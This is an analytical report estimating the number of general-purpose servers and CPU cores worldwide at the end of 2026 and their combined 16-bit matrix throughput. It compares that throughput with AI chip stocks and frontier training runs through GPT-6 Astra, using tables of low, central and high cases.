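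*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported that revenue from non-accelerated servers fell slightly in the first quarter despite strong orders, because memory, CPUs and hard drives were scarce. In the second quarter, shipments of these servers were 16.7% higher than a year earlier, and their average price was up by a third. DIGITIMES's *Global server market, 1Q 2026* (2026) had predicted that shipments of all servers would pass 5 million in the second quarter, but they reached about 4.9 million. *Global server market, 2Q 2026* (Hsiao, 2026) now predicts that they will pass 5 million in the third. Large American cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter than in the first, but shipments by brands such as Dell fell by 5.6%, partly because ordinary companies were reluctant to pay the higher prices.

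Even so, this boom changes the world's total number of servers only slowly. A 16.7% increase on 13.5 million new servers a year adds 2.3 million, about 3% of the total. Some of those may not be running yet, since IDC saw signs that buyers were stocking up ahead of further shortages.

The effect on retirements could be larger. Companies that can't get new servers may keep their old ones longer, and if the average lifetime rose by half a year, the stock would grow by about 6 million. But DIGITIMES found that in the first quarter some enterprise customers started replacing servers early because prices were rising. Without data on retirements in 2026, the central estimate keeps the lifetime at 5.7 years.

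The estimate uses 15 million servers for the 2026 cohort. The second quarter's rate would give 15.8 million over a full year, but the first quarter was weaker. These figures are well above what Berkeley Lab's model would imply. Using data up to November 2025, Smith and colleagues expected the American stock of conventional servers to grow by less than 2% a year, reaching only 29.6 million in 2030.

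### A check against electricity use

Much higher counts are in circulation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Security Audit of intel ICE Driver for e810 Network Interface Card*, arrived at 220 million servers. This was an undergraduate project on the security of a network card, and O'Sullivan wanted a rough idea of how many machines a flaw might affect. He started from a published figure of 11,800 data centers and guessed how many servers each type holds:

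| Type of data center | Share of sites | Servers per site | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 50% | 2,000 | 11.8 |
| Cloud and hyperscale | 15% | 50,000 | 88.5 |
| Colocation | 30% | 500 | 1.8 |
| "Mega" | 5% | 200,000 | 118 |

The two largest types of data center account for 94% of the servers, so the total depends almost entirely on two guesses about how many servers each type holds per site. Microsoft's data centers held an average of 20,000 servers each in 2021. Using that average for both types lowers the total from 220 million to 61 million.

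Electricity use gives a better reason to reject O'Sullivan's higher figure of 220 million servers. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that a typical two-CPU server draws 600 watts at full load and 36% of that when idle. At the rates of use they assume for 2023, it would average about 280 watts in a company's own data center and 400 in a hyperscale one. At 350 watts each, 220 million servers would use about 675 terawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. All the world's data centers together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. O'Sullivan's figure is also too high to match shipments. If each server runs for 5.7 years, maintaining 220 million would require buying 39 million a year, about twice DIGITIMES's record total for 2026.

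The IEA estimates that servers use around 60% of data centers' electricity, or about 250 terawatt-hours in 2024. If all of them were general-purpose and drew 350 watts each, there would be 81 million. The estimated 68 million general-purpose servers that year would use between 180 and 210 terawatt-hours at 300 to 350 watts each, leaving 40 to 70 terawatt-hours for accelerated servers. With about 5 million accelerated servers, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.6 kilowatts each. Smith and colleagues estimate that servers with custom AI chips drew an average of 0.95 kilowatts over 2024 and that the largest GPU servers drew more, so the estimate of 68 million is reasonably consistent with the IEA's electricity figure.

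This support is weakened because the two estimates share a source. According to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), its model relies on IDC for both the stock of equipment and how it operates. If IDC missed 10 million servers, the IEA probably missed their electricity use too. The check can rule out 220 million servers, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 65 million from 80 million.

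### From servers to CPUs

Most general-purpose servers have two sockets, but one-socket models are becoming more common. Smith and colleagues report that one-socket servers made up 7% of American shipments in 2018 and should reach about 30% in 2028. If the share rises steadily and is similar elsewhere, it is about 25% in 2026, which gives an average of 1.75 sockets per new server. IDC classifies servers by how many CPUs they can hold, so this average is slightly too high as a count of CPUs, because some two-socket servers are sold with one socket empty. It also leaves out the few servers with four or more sockets, which makes it slightly too low.

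We can test the average against CPU sales, though the comparison takes some care. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026), Intel and AMD shipped 7.83 million server CPUs in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.13 million in the third, 23% more than a year earlier.

Not all of these CPUs go into servers. TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* gives second-quarter figures from Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales. Mercury's count of server CPUs includes chips for networking and storage equipment. AMD had 34.5% of that count, and 46.4% of a narrower count limited to the main server lines, Intel's Xeon SP and AMD's EPYC. If nearly all of AMD's chips in the full count are EPYCs, the main lines make up 34.5 ÷ 46.4, or 74%, of the total. Applying that share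 to Jon Peddie Research's number gives 5.8 million CPUs.

Arm-based chips add to this total. Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* reports Mercury's estimate that Arm had 13.2% of server CPUs in the first quarter, which would be about 1.2 million chips. Mercury warns that its Arm figures are less certain than its other figures.

These add up to 7 million CPUs. Accelerated servers use about 1.4 million of them, at two per server. That leaves 5.6 million for the 3.95 million general-purpose servers that IDC's figures imply, or 1.4 CPUs per server. If all the networking and storage chips also went into servers, the ratio would be 1.9. The estimate of 1.75 CPUs per server falls between the two, so the CPU sales and server shipments are at least compatible.

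The same sources show who made the CPUs, which matters because only some designs have matrix units. AMD's share of Intel and AMD server CPUs rose from 25.7% at the end of 2024 to 28.8% a year later, according to heise's *Processors*, and to 35.5% by the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026). Those shares include the networking and storage chips, most of which are Intel's. Without them, and with Arm included, Intel made about 45% of the 7 million CPUs in the second quarter of 2026, AMD 38% and the makers of Arm-based chips 17%.

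### What host CPUs would add

The estimates in this section leave out accelerated servers, and therefore the host CPUs in them. Shehabi and colleagues assume that each accelerated server has two CPUs. The world has about 10 million accelerated servers, which implies about 20 million host CPUs. Including them would raise the total number of server CPUs by about 15%.

Their share of new CPUs is higher, around a fifth in the second quarter of 2026, and is likely to rise. FactSet reports that AI systems used to have one CPU for every eight GPUs, are moving towards one for every four, and could eventually have one for every one or two GPUs.

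Many host CPUs are Arm-based. Nvidia had shipped 2.5 million of its Grace CPUs by May 2026, all of them inside GPU systems. According to Techzine, they were a major reason shipments of Arm server chips nearly doubled in a year. From late 2026, host CPUs become harder to distinguish from the CPUs of general-purpose servers, because Nvidia has begun to offer its next CPU, Vera, on its own as well as in GPU systems. A Vera chip may be either a host CPU or the main processor of a general-purpose server.

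### Cores in each cohort

Most buyers choose server chips with far fewer cores than the largest models, such as the 256-core chips that FactSet expects AMD to ship in its new Venice line at the end of 2026. The largest chips get the most attention, so specification sheets are a poor guide to the number of cores in use.

The best evidence on cores per CPU comes from Shehabi and colleagues, who were trying to determine how much power a typical new two-CPU server draws at full load. Analysts had told them 1,000 watts or more. Results published by SPEC, an organization that runs standard performance tests, averaged about 750 watts, and a database of server energy tests kept by the Green Grid, an industry group, averaged 600. The servers in the two sets of tests differed mainly in their chips, with about 150 cores per CPU in the SPEC results and about 50 in the Green Grid database. IDC's data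 on servers shipped to data centers were closer to 50.

That average describes new servers in about 2023 and 2024, so older and newer servers need their own figures. In 2018 Intel's top model had 28 cores. If the average chip that year had 20, the average grew by about 18% a year to reach 50 in the winter of 2023–24. At that rate, it would be 64 cores in 2025 and 75 in 2026. Growth may well have sped up. FactSet reports that the average price of Intel's server CPUs rose by 48% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mostly because customers switched to models with many cores. Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips now have well over 100 cores, though small companies still buy servers with far fewer.

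The table applies these figures to the central estimate for the end of 2026. A lifetime of 5.7 years means that all servers from 2022 to 2026 are still running, along with 70% of those from 2021.

| Cohort | Servers running (millions) | CPUs per server | CPUs (millions) | Cores per CPU | Cores (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.4 | 1.86 | 16 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 1.84 | 22 | 39 | 0.9 |
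| 2023 | 12.0 | 1.82 | 22 | 46 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 12.0 | 1.79 | 21 | 54 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 13.5 | 1.77 | 24 | 64 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 15.0 | 1.75 | 26 | 75 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **72.9** | **1.80** | **131** | **54** | **7.0** |

The average server has 97 cores. Servers from 2025 and 2026 are 39% of the total but have half the cores, so the 2026 boom affects computing capacity more than the number of machines. Using SPEC's 150 cores per CPU for all servers would give almost 20 billion cores, nearly three times the estimate here.

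### Low, central and high cases

The low case starts from Gartner's shipment figures. Subtracting accelerated servers leaves 9 million general-purpose servers shipped in 2025, and the case assumes 10 million in each of the other years. It also assumes that servers last five years, as implied by Gartner's forecast of hyperscalers' replacements in 2024, and that the average new CPU stays at 50 cores after 2023. Finally, it assumes an average of 1.5 CPUs per server, which is near the bottom of the range consistent with CPU sales.

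The high case starts from DIGITIMES's shipment figures, with 17 million general-purpose servers in 2026 and 14 million in each earlier year. It assumes that servers last six years, the period Microsoft and Alphabet use in their accounts. It also assumes that each server has 1.9 CPUs on average, and that the average new CPU has 60 cores in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 100 in 2026.

| | Low | Central | High |
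|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers shipped in 2026 (millions) | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Lifetime (years) | 5 | 5.7 | 6 |
| **Servers running at the end of 2026 (millions)** | **49** | **73** | **87** |
| CPUs (millions) | 74 | 131 | 165 |
| Average cores per CPU | 47 | 54 | 61 |
| **Cores (billions)** | **3.5** | **7.0** | **10.1** |
| Average watts per server, if all of them use 195 terawatt-hours a year | 454 | 305 | 256 |

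The last row uses Gartner's forecast of the electricity that conventional servers would use in 2026. Only the central case gives a wattage per server within the range of 280 to 400 watts derived from Berkeley Lab's assumptions. But Gartner presumably calculated the electricity from its own server count. If that count is low and its wattage per server is high, the forecast would make the other cases look less plausible than they are.

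The low case has a more serious problem, because it would mean the United States had more than half of the world's general-purpose servers at the end of 2024, up from little more than a third in 2010. This is possible, since American buyers accounted for 67% of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but much of that money went on accelerated servers. The high case would mean the American share had fallen to 32%, which is easier to believe given how much China has built. The true number is therefore more likely to be above the central estimate than far below it.

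The high case has less than twice as many servers as the low case but almost three times as many cores, because the uncertainties about shipments, sockets and chips multiply. The easiest way to narrow the range would be to get better data on core counts, which IDC already has. Shehabi and colleagues used IDC's figures to confirm their average of about 50 cores, but did not publish a breakdown by year.

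## The combined matrix throughput of the world's server CPUs

At the end of 2026, the CPUs in the world's general-purpose servers have a combined peak of about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, equal to that of about 5.6 million H100s. The plausible range is 1.8 to 10.7 million H100s. About a quarter of the cores have matrix units, and those cores provide four-fifths of the total. AI chips have roughly eight times as much capacity. While doing their normal work, the servers could use only a few percent of their peak for training.

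### A speed for each cohort

The 7.0 billion cores of the central case still need a clock rate and a number of operations per cycle.

The central case uses a clock speed of 2.4 GHz for every core, since the server chips in the earlier peak calculations had clock speeds of 2.0 to 2.6 GHz.

In FP32, most Intel cores and AMD's newest ones do 64 operations per cycle, and nearly all others do 32. The faster cores probably make up half to two-thirds of each cohort, so each cohort averages close to 50.

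*Matrix units.* Only Intel's CPUs have matrix units in large numbers, so the share of cores with them depends largely on Intel's market share. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a yearly report from a think tank under China's industry ministry, cites Mercury Research figures in which Intel's share of data center CPUs fell from 71% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, while AMD's rose from 20% to 26%. By the second quarter of 2026, Intel made about 45% of CPUs in the main server lines. Its share of cores is probably lower, because AMD and Arm-based chips tend to have more cores each. Some Intel chips also lack matrix units (AMX), including older models still on sale in 2023 and the Xeon 6 versions with efficiency cores. The central case therefore assumes that 25% of the cores shipped in 2023 have AMX, and 35% of those shipped since.

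For 16-bit arithmetic on cores without AMX, this estimate uses the FP32 rate for servers from 2021 and 2022. After that, more and more AMD and Arm-based chips have BF16 instructions, so the average per core rises from 70 operations per cycle in 2023 to 110 in 2026.

The table gives throughput in exaFLOP/s (EFLOP/s), or 10¹⁸ operations per second. One EFLOP/s is the peak of about 1,000 H100s.

| Cohort | Cores (billions) | Share with AMX | FP32 | 16-bit, AMX cores | 16-bit, other cores | 16-bit, total |
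|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.52 | 0% | 62 | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | 0% | 103 | 0 | 103 | 103 |
| 2023 | 1.00 | 25% | 120 | 614 | 126 | 740 |
| 2024 | 1.16 | 35% | 139 | 998 | 145 | 1,143 |
| 2025 | 1.53 | 35% | 184 | 1,316 | 239 | 1,555 |
| 2026 | 1.97 | 35% | 236 | 1,695 | 338 | 2,033 |
| **Total** | **7.04** | **27%** | **845** | **4,623** | **1,013** | **5,636** |

For example, 35% of the 1.97 billion cores in 2026 is 0.69 billion. Each does 1,024 operations per cycle at 2.4 billion cycles per second, for a combined 1,695 EFLOP/s.

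Servers from 2025 and 2026 provide 64% of the 16-bit total, although they are 39% of the machines. Servers from 2021 and 2022 are 28% of the machines and provide 3% of the total.

### Low and high cases

The low case uses the number of cores implied by the low server count, a clock of 2.0 GHz, and an AMX share of 15% in 2023 and 25% since. The high case uses the number implied by the high server count, a clock of 2.6 GHz, and an AMX share of 30% in 2023 and 45% since. Operations per cycle stay the same. All throughputs are in EFLOP/s.

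| Cohort | Low: cores (billions) | Low: FP32 | Low: 16-bit | High: cores (billions) | High: FP32 | High: 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | – | 0.88 | 114 | 114 |
| 2022 | 0.59 | 59 | 59 | 1.04 | 135 | 135 |
| 2023 | 0.69 | 69 | 294 | 1.22 | 159 | 1,133 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 75 | 474 | 1.60 | 207 | 2,095 |
| 2025 | 0.68 | 68 | 447 | 2.13 | 277 | 2,854 |
| 2026 | 0.75 | 75 | 508 | 3.23 | 420 | 4,378 |
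| **Total** | **3.45** | **345** | **1,781** | **10.09** | **1,312** | **10,709** |

The high total is six times the low one. Since each case pushes every input in the same direction, the true figure is probably well inside the range. Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, gives a better idea of what matters:

| Input | Low value | High value | Effect on the 16-bit total |
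|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cores with AMX | 15%, then 25% | 30%, then 45% | −22% to +20% |
| Cores per new CPU, 2024 to 2026 | 50 throughout | 60, 80 and 100 | −20% to +21% |
| Servers shipped per year | 9 to 10 million | 14 to 17 million | −27% to +12% |
| Clock rate | 2.0 GHz | 2.6 GHz | −17% to +8% |
| CPUs per server | 1.5 | 1.9 | −16% to +7% |
| Server lifetime | 5 years | 6 years | About −1% to less than +1% |

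The total is slightly more sensitive to the share of CPUs with AMX than to any other input. That share is also the least well-supported input, because market researchers count CPUs by maker rather than by instruction set. If no CPUs had matrix units, the total would be about 1,440 EFLOP/s, a quarter of the central estimate.

Uncertainty about how long servers stay in use makes it hard to count them, but it has little effect on their combined matrix throughput, because the oldest servers have few cores and no matrix units.

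### Beside the stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold chips totaling more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published the data in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents were new that year. More recent data show quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add 25 million, bringing the total to 40 million by the end of the year. If the whole stock instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's average since 2022, it would reach 50 million. The lower figure looks more likely because Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown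 in additions, though they aren't statistically significant.

The server CPUs' 5.6 million H100-equivalents are therefore 11 to 14% of the AI chips' capacity. The share is about 4% in the low case and about a quarter in the high case. The comparison is slightly imprecise because Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed and counts all chips sold, including any that have failed or been retired.

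For a year earlier, the same method gives the servers about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the AI chips' 15 million. The servers' capacity grew by about half in 2026 because new servers with AMX replaced old ones without it. But the stock of AI chips roughly tripled, so the servers' capacity halved relative to that of the AI chips.

We also know the stock of AI chips much better. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of these chips in all of 2024, and their combined matrix throughput is half the central estimate for all the world's general-purpose servers.

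### Operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives operations per joule. Shehabi and colleagues assume that the full-load power of a typical two-CPU server rises from 600 watts in 2023 to 782 watts in 2028, which implies about 700 watts for a 2026 model. Based partly on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, they estimate that a server with eight H100s uses an average of 7.9 kilowatts during intensive training.

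| Hardware | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Power at full load | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 server with two 75-core CPUs, no AMX | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 0.7 kW | 0.06 |
| The same server with AMX | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 kW | 0.5 |
| All 73 million general-purpose servers | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 44 GW | 0.13 |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 kW | 1.0 |

The total for all servers assumes 600 watts each, since many are older or have only one CPU. By these figures, a server with AMX is half as efficient as a server full of H100s, which is surprisingly good. The gap would probably be wider on real work, because AMX is unlikely to get as close to its peak as accelerators do, and because a server using its matrix units heavily may draw more than 700 watts.

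Newer AI chips are more efficient than the H100. The 15 million H100-equivalents estimated by Epoch AI need a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder, which works out to up to 1.5 trillion operations per joule. That is about 12 times the average for general-purpose servers.

Running all those servers at full load would also roughly double their electricity use. Gartner forecasts that conventional servers will use 195 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 22 gigawatts, compared with the 44 they would draw at full load. The extra 22 gigawatts would add about 190 terawatt-hours a year before cooling, slightly more than the 175 that Gartner expects all AI-optimized servers to use in 2026. Existing grid connections might be able to supply the extra power, because Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers use only about half of the capacity they have requested. However,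 much of the unused capacity is there for backup and maintenance.

### Chinese counts of general computing power

CAICT publishes the closest thing to a check on the FP32 total. It divides computing power into "basic" (ordinary servers), "intelligent" (AI servers) and supercomputing. Basic computing power counts servers only and leaves out personal computers and phones, according to the translator's summary of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, the first edition. The later reports give the formula:

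**basic computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped in the year × average speed of a server that year)**

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* used the cohort method, with a server lifetime of six years, and estimated the world's basic computing power at 369 EFLOP/s in FP32 for 2021. The later edition gives 497 EFLOP/s for 2023, of which China had 140.4 EFLOP/s.

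Applying the central case's method to the end of 2023 gives a total of about 510 EFLOP/s, within 3% of CAICT's figure. This assumes 12 million servers a year from 2018 to 2023, average core counts rising from 20 to 46 per CPU, and the same clock speed and FP32 rate as the central case. China shipped 21.9 million general-purpose servers in those six years, so CAICT's estimate for China works out to an average of 6.4 trillion FLOP/s per server, compared with 7.0 trillion in the central case.

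Growth rates also match fairly well. CAICT's world figure grew by 16% a year from 2021 to 2023. At that rate, it would reach about 780 EFLOP/s in 2026, compared with 845 in the central case. China's general-purpose capacity grew by 20.6% in 2024, according to a study by IDC and the server maker Inspur, as reported by the journalist 谷.

Such close agreement is partly luck, and it is not fully independent, because CAICT also uses IDC's data. But CAICT set its own average speed per server, which was the step with the least support. Its report helps with two other inputs as well:

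- IDC counted 11.97 million servers shipped worldwide in 2023, 21% fewer than in 2022. Subtracting AI servers leaves about 14.3 million general-purpose servers in 2022 and 10.8 million in 2023. The average is 12.5 million, close to the 12 million a year in the central case. Using the actual figures for each year would change the 16-bit total by only 1%.
- CAICT gives the United States 36% of the world's basic computing power and China 28%. The central case put the American share of servers at 39% at the end of 2024, while the low case implied more than half. This is another reason to think the low case is too low.

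CAICT's figure says nothing about matrix units, because it uses FP32. It supports the 845 EFLOP/s but not the 5,636.

China's headline totals are harder to use. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the industry ministry's total of 280 EFLOP/s at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOP/s of "intelligent" (AI) computing. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) confirms that the 280 EFLOP/s is in FP32. The other 190 EFLOP/s would come mostly from ordinary servers. But the total depends on what is counted. For 2023, the ministry reported 230 EFLOP/s by counting computing infrastructure, such as data centers and AI computing centers, while CAICT reported 435 EFLOP/s by counting equipment shipped.

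More recent announcements use FP16. CGTN (2026) reported 1,880 EFLOP/s of intelligent computing in China at the end of March 2026, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported 2,400 at the end of June. Much of the jump from the 90 EFLOP/s for 2024 comes from the change from FP32 to FP16, because accelerators are many times faster in FP16. Taken at face value, 2,400 EFLOP/s in FP16 equals 2.4 million H100s, less than half the peak of the world's server CPUs.

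### The 2023 estimate for GPUs and TPUs

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) used money instead of shipments, as its older estimate for 2015 had done:

1. Market research firms' figures gave the amount spent on GPUs each year.
2. A trend in price and performance gave the FP32 FLOP/s that each dollar bought.
3. Assumed lifetimes, with an average of six years in the best guess, gave the share of each year's GPUs still working.
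4. Adding up the years gave 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Google's TPUs, the company's own AI chips, added less than 1%.

AI Impacts' best guess for GPUs was 3,980 EFLOP/s, with a range of 1,410 to 7,770 EFLOP/s. It left out CPUs but suggested that other methods might be able to include them. CAICT's figures imply that the world's servers had roughly 430 EFLOP/s in FP32 at the time, about a tenth of the GPU estimate.

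Most of those GPUs were probably not in data centers. Epoch AI's data show that AI chips sold between the start of 2022 and March 2023 amounted to only about 0.4 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the AI Impacts total in the same unit. The market figures that AI Impacts used covered all GPUs, apparently including graphics circuits built into laptop processors. Its estimate is therefore a measure of the world's graphics hardware, much of it in gaming computers, and a poor guide to the stock of AI chips. AI Impacts later added that the estimate probably reflects maximum rather than typical performance.

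### How busy the servers already are

All of these totals are peaks, and the servers already have work to do. Shehabi and colleagues assume the following average utilization for ordinary servers, following trends from the 2016 edition of their report:

| Type of site | 2014 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own and small data centers | 11% | 20% |
| Colocation | 21% | 35% |
| Hyperscale | 45% | 50% |

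About 80% of American servers are now in colocation and hyperscale sites. If the two types of site hold equal numbers of servers, the average server in 2026 is about 37% busy, leaving 63% of capacity idle. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements. Job records published by Google and Alibaba can be used to test them, but only for a sample of clusters at those two companies.

The 63% is an average over the year, and less of it is available to a job that needs many servers at once. Demand for websites and business software rises and falls through the day, so the servers in one region tend to be busy at the same hours. Owners also keep spare machines for sudden peaks and failures. A cloud customer may leave a rented virtual machine idle, and the cloud company can't simply take it back.

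Idle server time is also hard to use for training. A server that is 40% busy usually has some work on many of its cores, and that work takes up memory and cache. In ordinary training, all machines finish a step before any starts the next, so a server that suddenly gets busy with its normal work delays all the others.

Between 20% and 60% of capacity is probably both idle and usable at the same time. The top of that range is close to the average idle share, and the bottom allows for daily peaks, reserves and rented machines.

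AI servers have idle time too. Smith and colleagues assume that servers used for training are 80% busy, and that those running finished models are as busy as servers in companies' own data centers, a little under 20% in 2026. About 30% of AI servers' power goes to training, so the average is again about 37%. If that is right, the idle AI chips at the end of 2026 have a peak throughput of 25 to 30 million H100-equivalents, around five times that of all general-purpose servers. The researchers warn that no verifiable data exist on how busy such servers typically are.

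### Links between ordinary servers

Smith and colleagues call CPU-only servers unsuitable for most model training, which needs the parallel processing of accelerators. They allocate even the CPU-only servers sold for AI entirely to running finished models. Both the speed of CPUs and the network between servers are obstacles to training. It takes about 22 new two-CPU servers with AMX to match the peak speed of one server with eight H100s, or about 200 without AMX.

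Ordinary data centers mostly use Ethernet. According to Shehabi and colleagues, ports faster than 50 gigabits per second made up 64% of installed Ethernet switch ports by about 2023. They expect that by 2028, 40% of ports will run at 100 gigabits and 34% at 200 or 400. Some of these ports connect switches to each other, so the servers' own links are probably slower on average.

AI clusters often have a separate network just for the accelerators. A typical server with eight H100s has a 400-gigabit port for each GPU. Relative to its arithmetic, that server has only slightly more network bandwidth than an ordinary server with a good link. It can do about 20,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, compared with about 30,000 for a new AMX server with a 100-gigabit link and 118,000 for the same AMX server with a 25-gigabit link.

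The bigger difference is in the connections between GPUs within a server. The eight GPUs exchange data over direct links at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, 36 times as fast as a 100-gigabit port. The 22 ordinary servers that replace them have to send all that traffic over Ethernet.

A rough calculation for a model with 13 billion parameters shows how much time the network could cost:

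1. Each token takes 6 × 13 × 10⁹ = 7.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A new AMX server that sustains 20% of its peak can process about 950 tokens per second.
2. After each step, the servers must add up their corrections to the parameters. In BF16 these take up 26 gigabytes, and the usual method makes each server send about twice that amount. Over a 100-gigabit link, this takes 4.2 seconds.
3. If a step covers 4 million tokens and 1,000 servers share it, each has 4,000 tokens, or 4.2 seconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic and communication take equally long, so at best they overlap completely.
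4. With 10,000 servers, each has only 0.42 seconds of arithmetic but still 4.2 seconds of communication. The cores work at most 10% of the time.

Adding servers beyond the first thousand therefore achieves almost nothing in this example. Larger steps, less communication or faster links would change the result, but an AI cluster has the same problem with far fewer machines.

### From peak to available throughput

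The rate that the servers could sustain on training while continuing their normal work is the peak multiplied by three fractions. The first is the fraction of peak that the arithmetic reaches. Tests by Cui and Liu imply an upper limit of about a third for AMX in matrix multiplication alone, so 15 to 30% is reasonable for training on one server. The second is the share of capacity that is idle and usable at once. The third is the fraction that remains after waiting for the network, which ranges from 10% for large groups of servers, as in the example, to 80% for small groups with fast links.

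| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of peak reached in training | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Share idle and usable at once | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share left after waiting for the network | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| **Available share of peak** | **0.3%** | **3%** | **14%** |
| Available throughput, from the central peak (EFLOP/s) | 17 | 180 | 810 |
| H100s doing the same work at 40% of their peak | 42,000 | 450,000 | 2 million |

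The middle figure, 180 EFLOP/s, is about 1% of what the world's AI chips could do if they all trained models at 40% of peak. It is a total across many separate groups of servers, so it doesn't mean that anyone could use all of it for one training run.

The available share varies by a factor of almost 50 between the low and high columns, and the peak by a factor of six. A better count of servers would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of what they could contribute. Measuring real training on a few hundred ordinary cloud servers would help more, because it would test the first and third discounts together.

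The second discount disappears if the owners stop all other work, which would shut down most of the world's websites, payment systems and business software. The middle case then rises from 3% to 8% of peak, or about 450 EFLOP/s, the output of 1.1 million H100s.

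## The server pool set against frontier training runs, 2012 to 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. In the central case, the spare capacity of all the world's general-purpose servers could do that much arithmetic in about two months. It would take about a week in the high case and six years in the low case. One large cloud fleet would need nearly two years, and a company with 2,000 servers more than 6,000 years. The world figure is only a comparison of totals, since nobody controls all those servers.

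### Training runs from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made neural networks popular again, trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Each had a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, so at 30% of peak the run took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The first runs above 10²³ FLOP produced AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind published in 2017. Both programs used over ten times as much computation as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI. Language models were still small. Training GPT-1 in 2018 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 3.15 × 10²³ operations by the standard rule.

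Most of the later figures in the table are from Epoch AI. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is also Epoch AI's, from a New York Times chart described in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | GPUs and running time |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Over 10²³ | Epoch AI |
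| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and running time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, running time and company statements |
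| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10²⁷ | Epoch AI |

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits what OpenAI and Nvidia have said about the hardware. The run used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit throughput of an H100. At 30 to 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would take four to five months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a plausible length for a training run.

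The same check gives a less plausible result for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, in which the chips could have done 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at their 16-bit peak. The run's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 57% of that, a higher share than large runs usually reach. Part of the training may have used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Both rely on public statements from xAI, the developer, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

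### How much the developers disclose

Estimates of training compute are best for models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Epoch AI gives no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, because the companies have published too little about them. Anthropic rarely says anything about training compute. It did tell Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) reposted.

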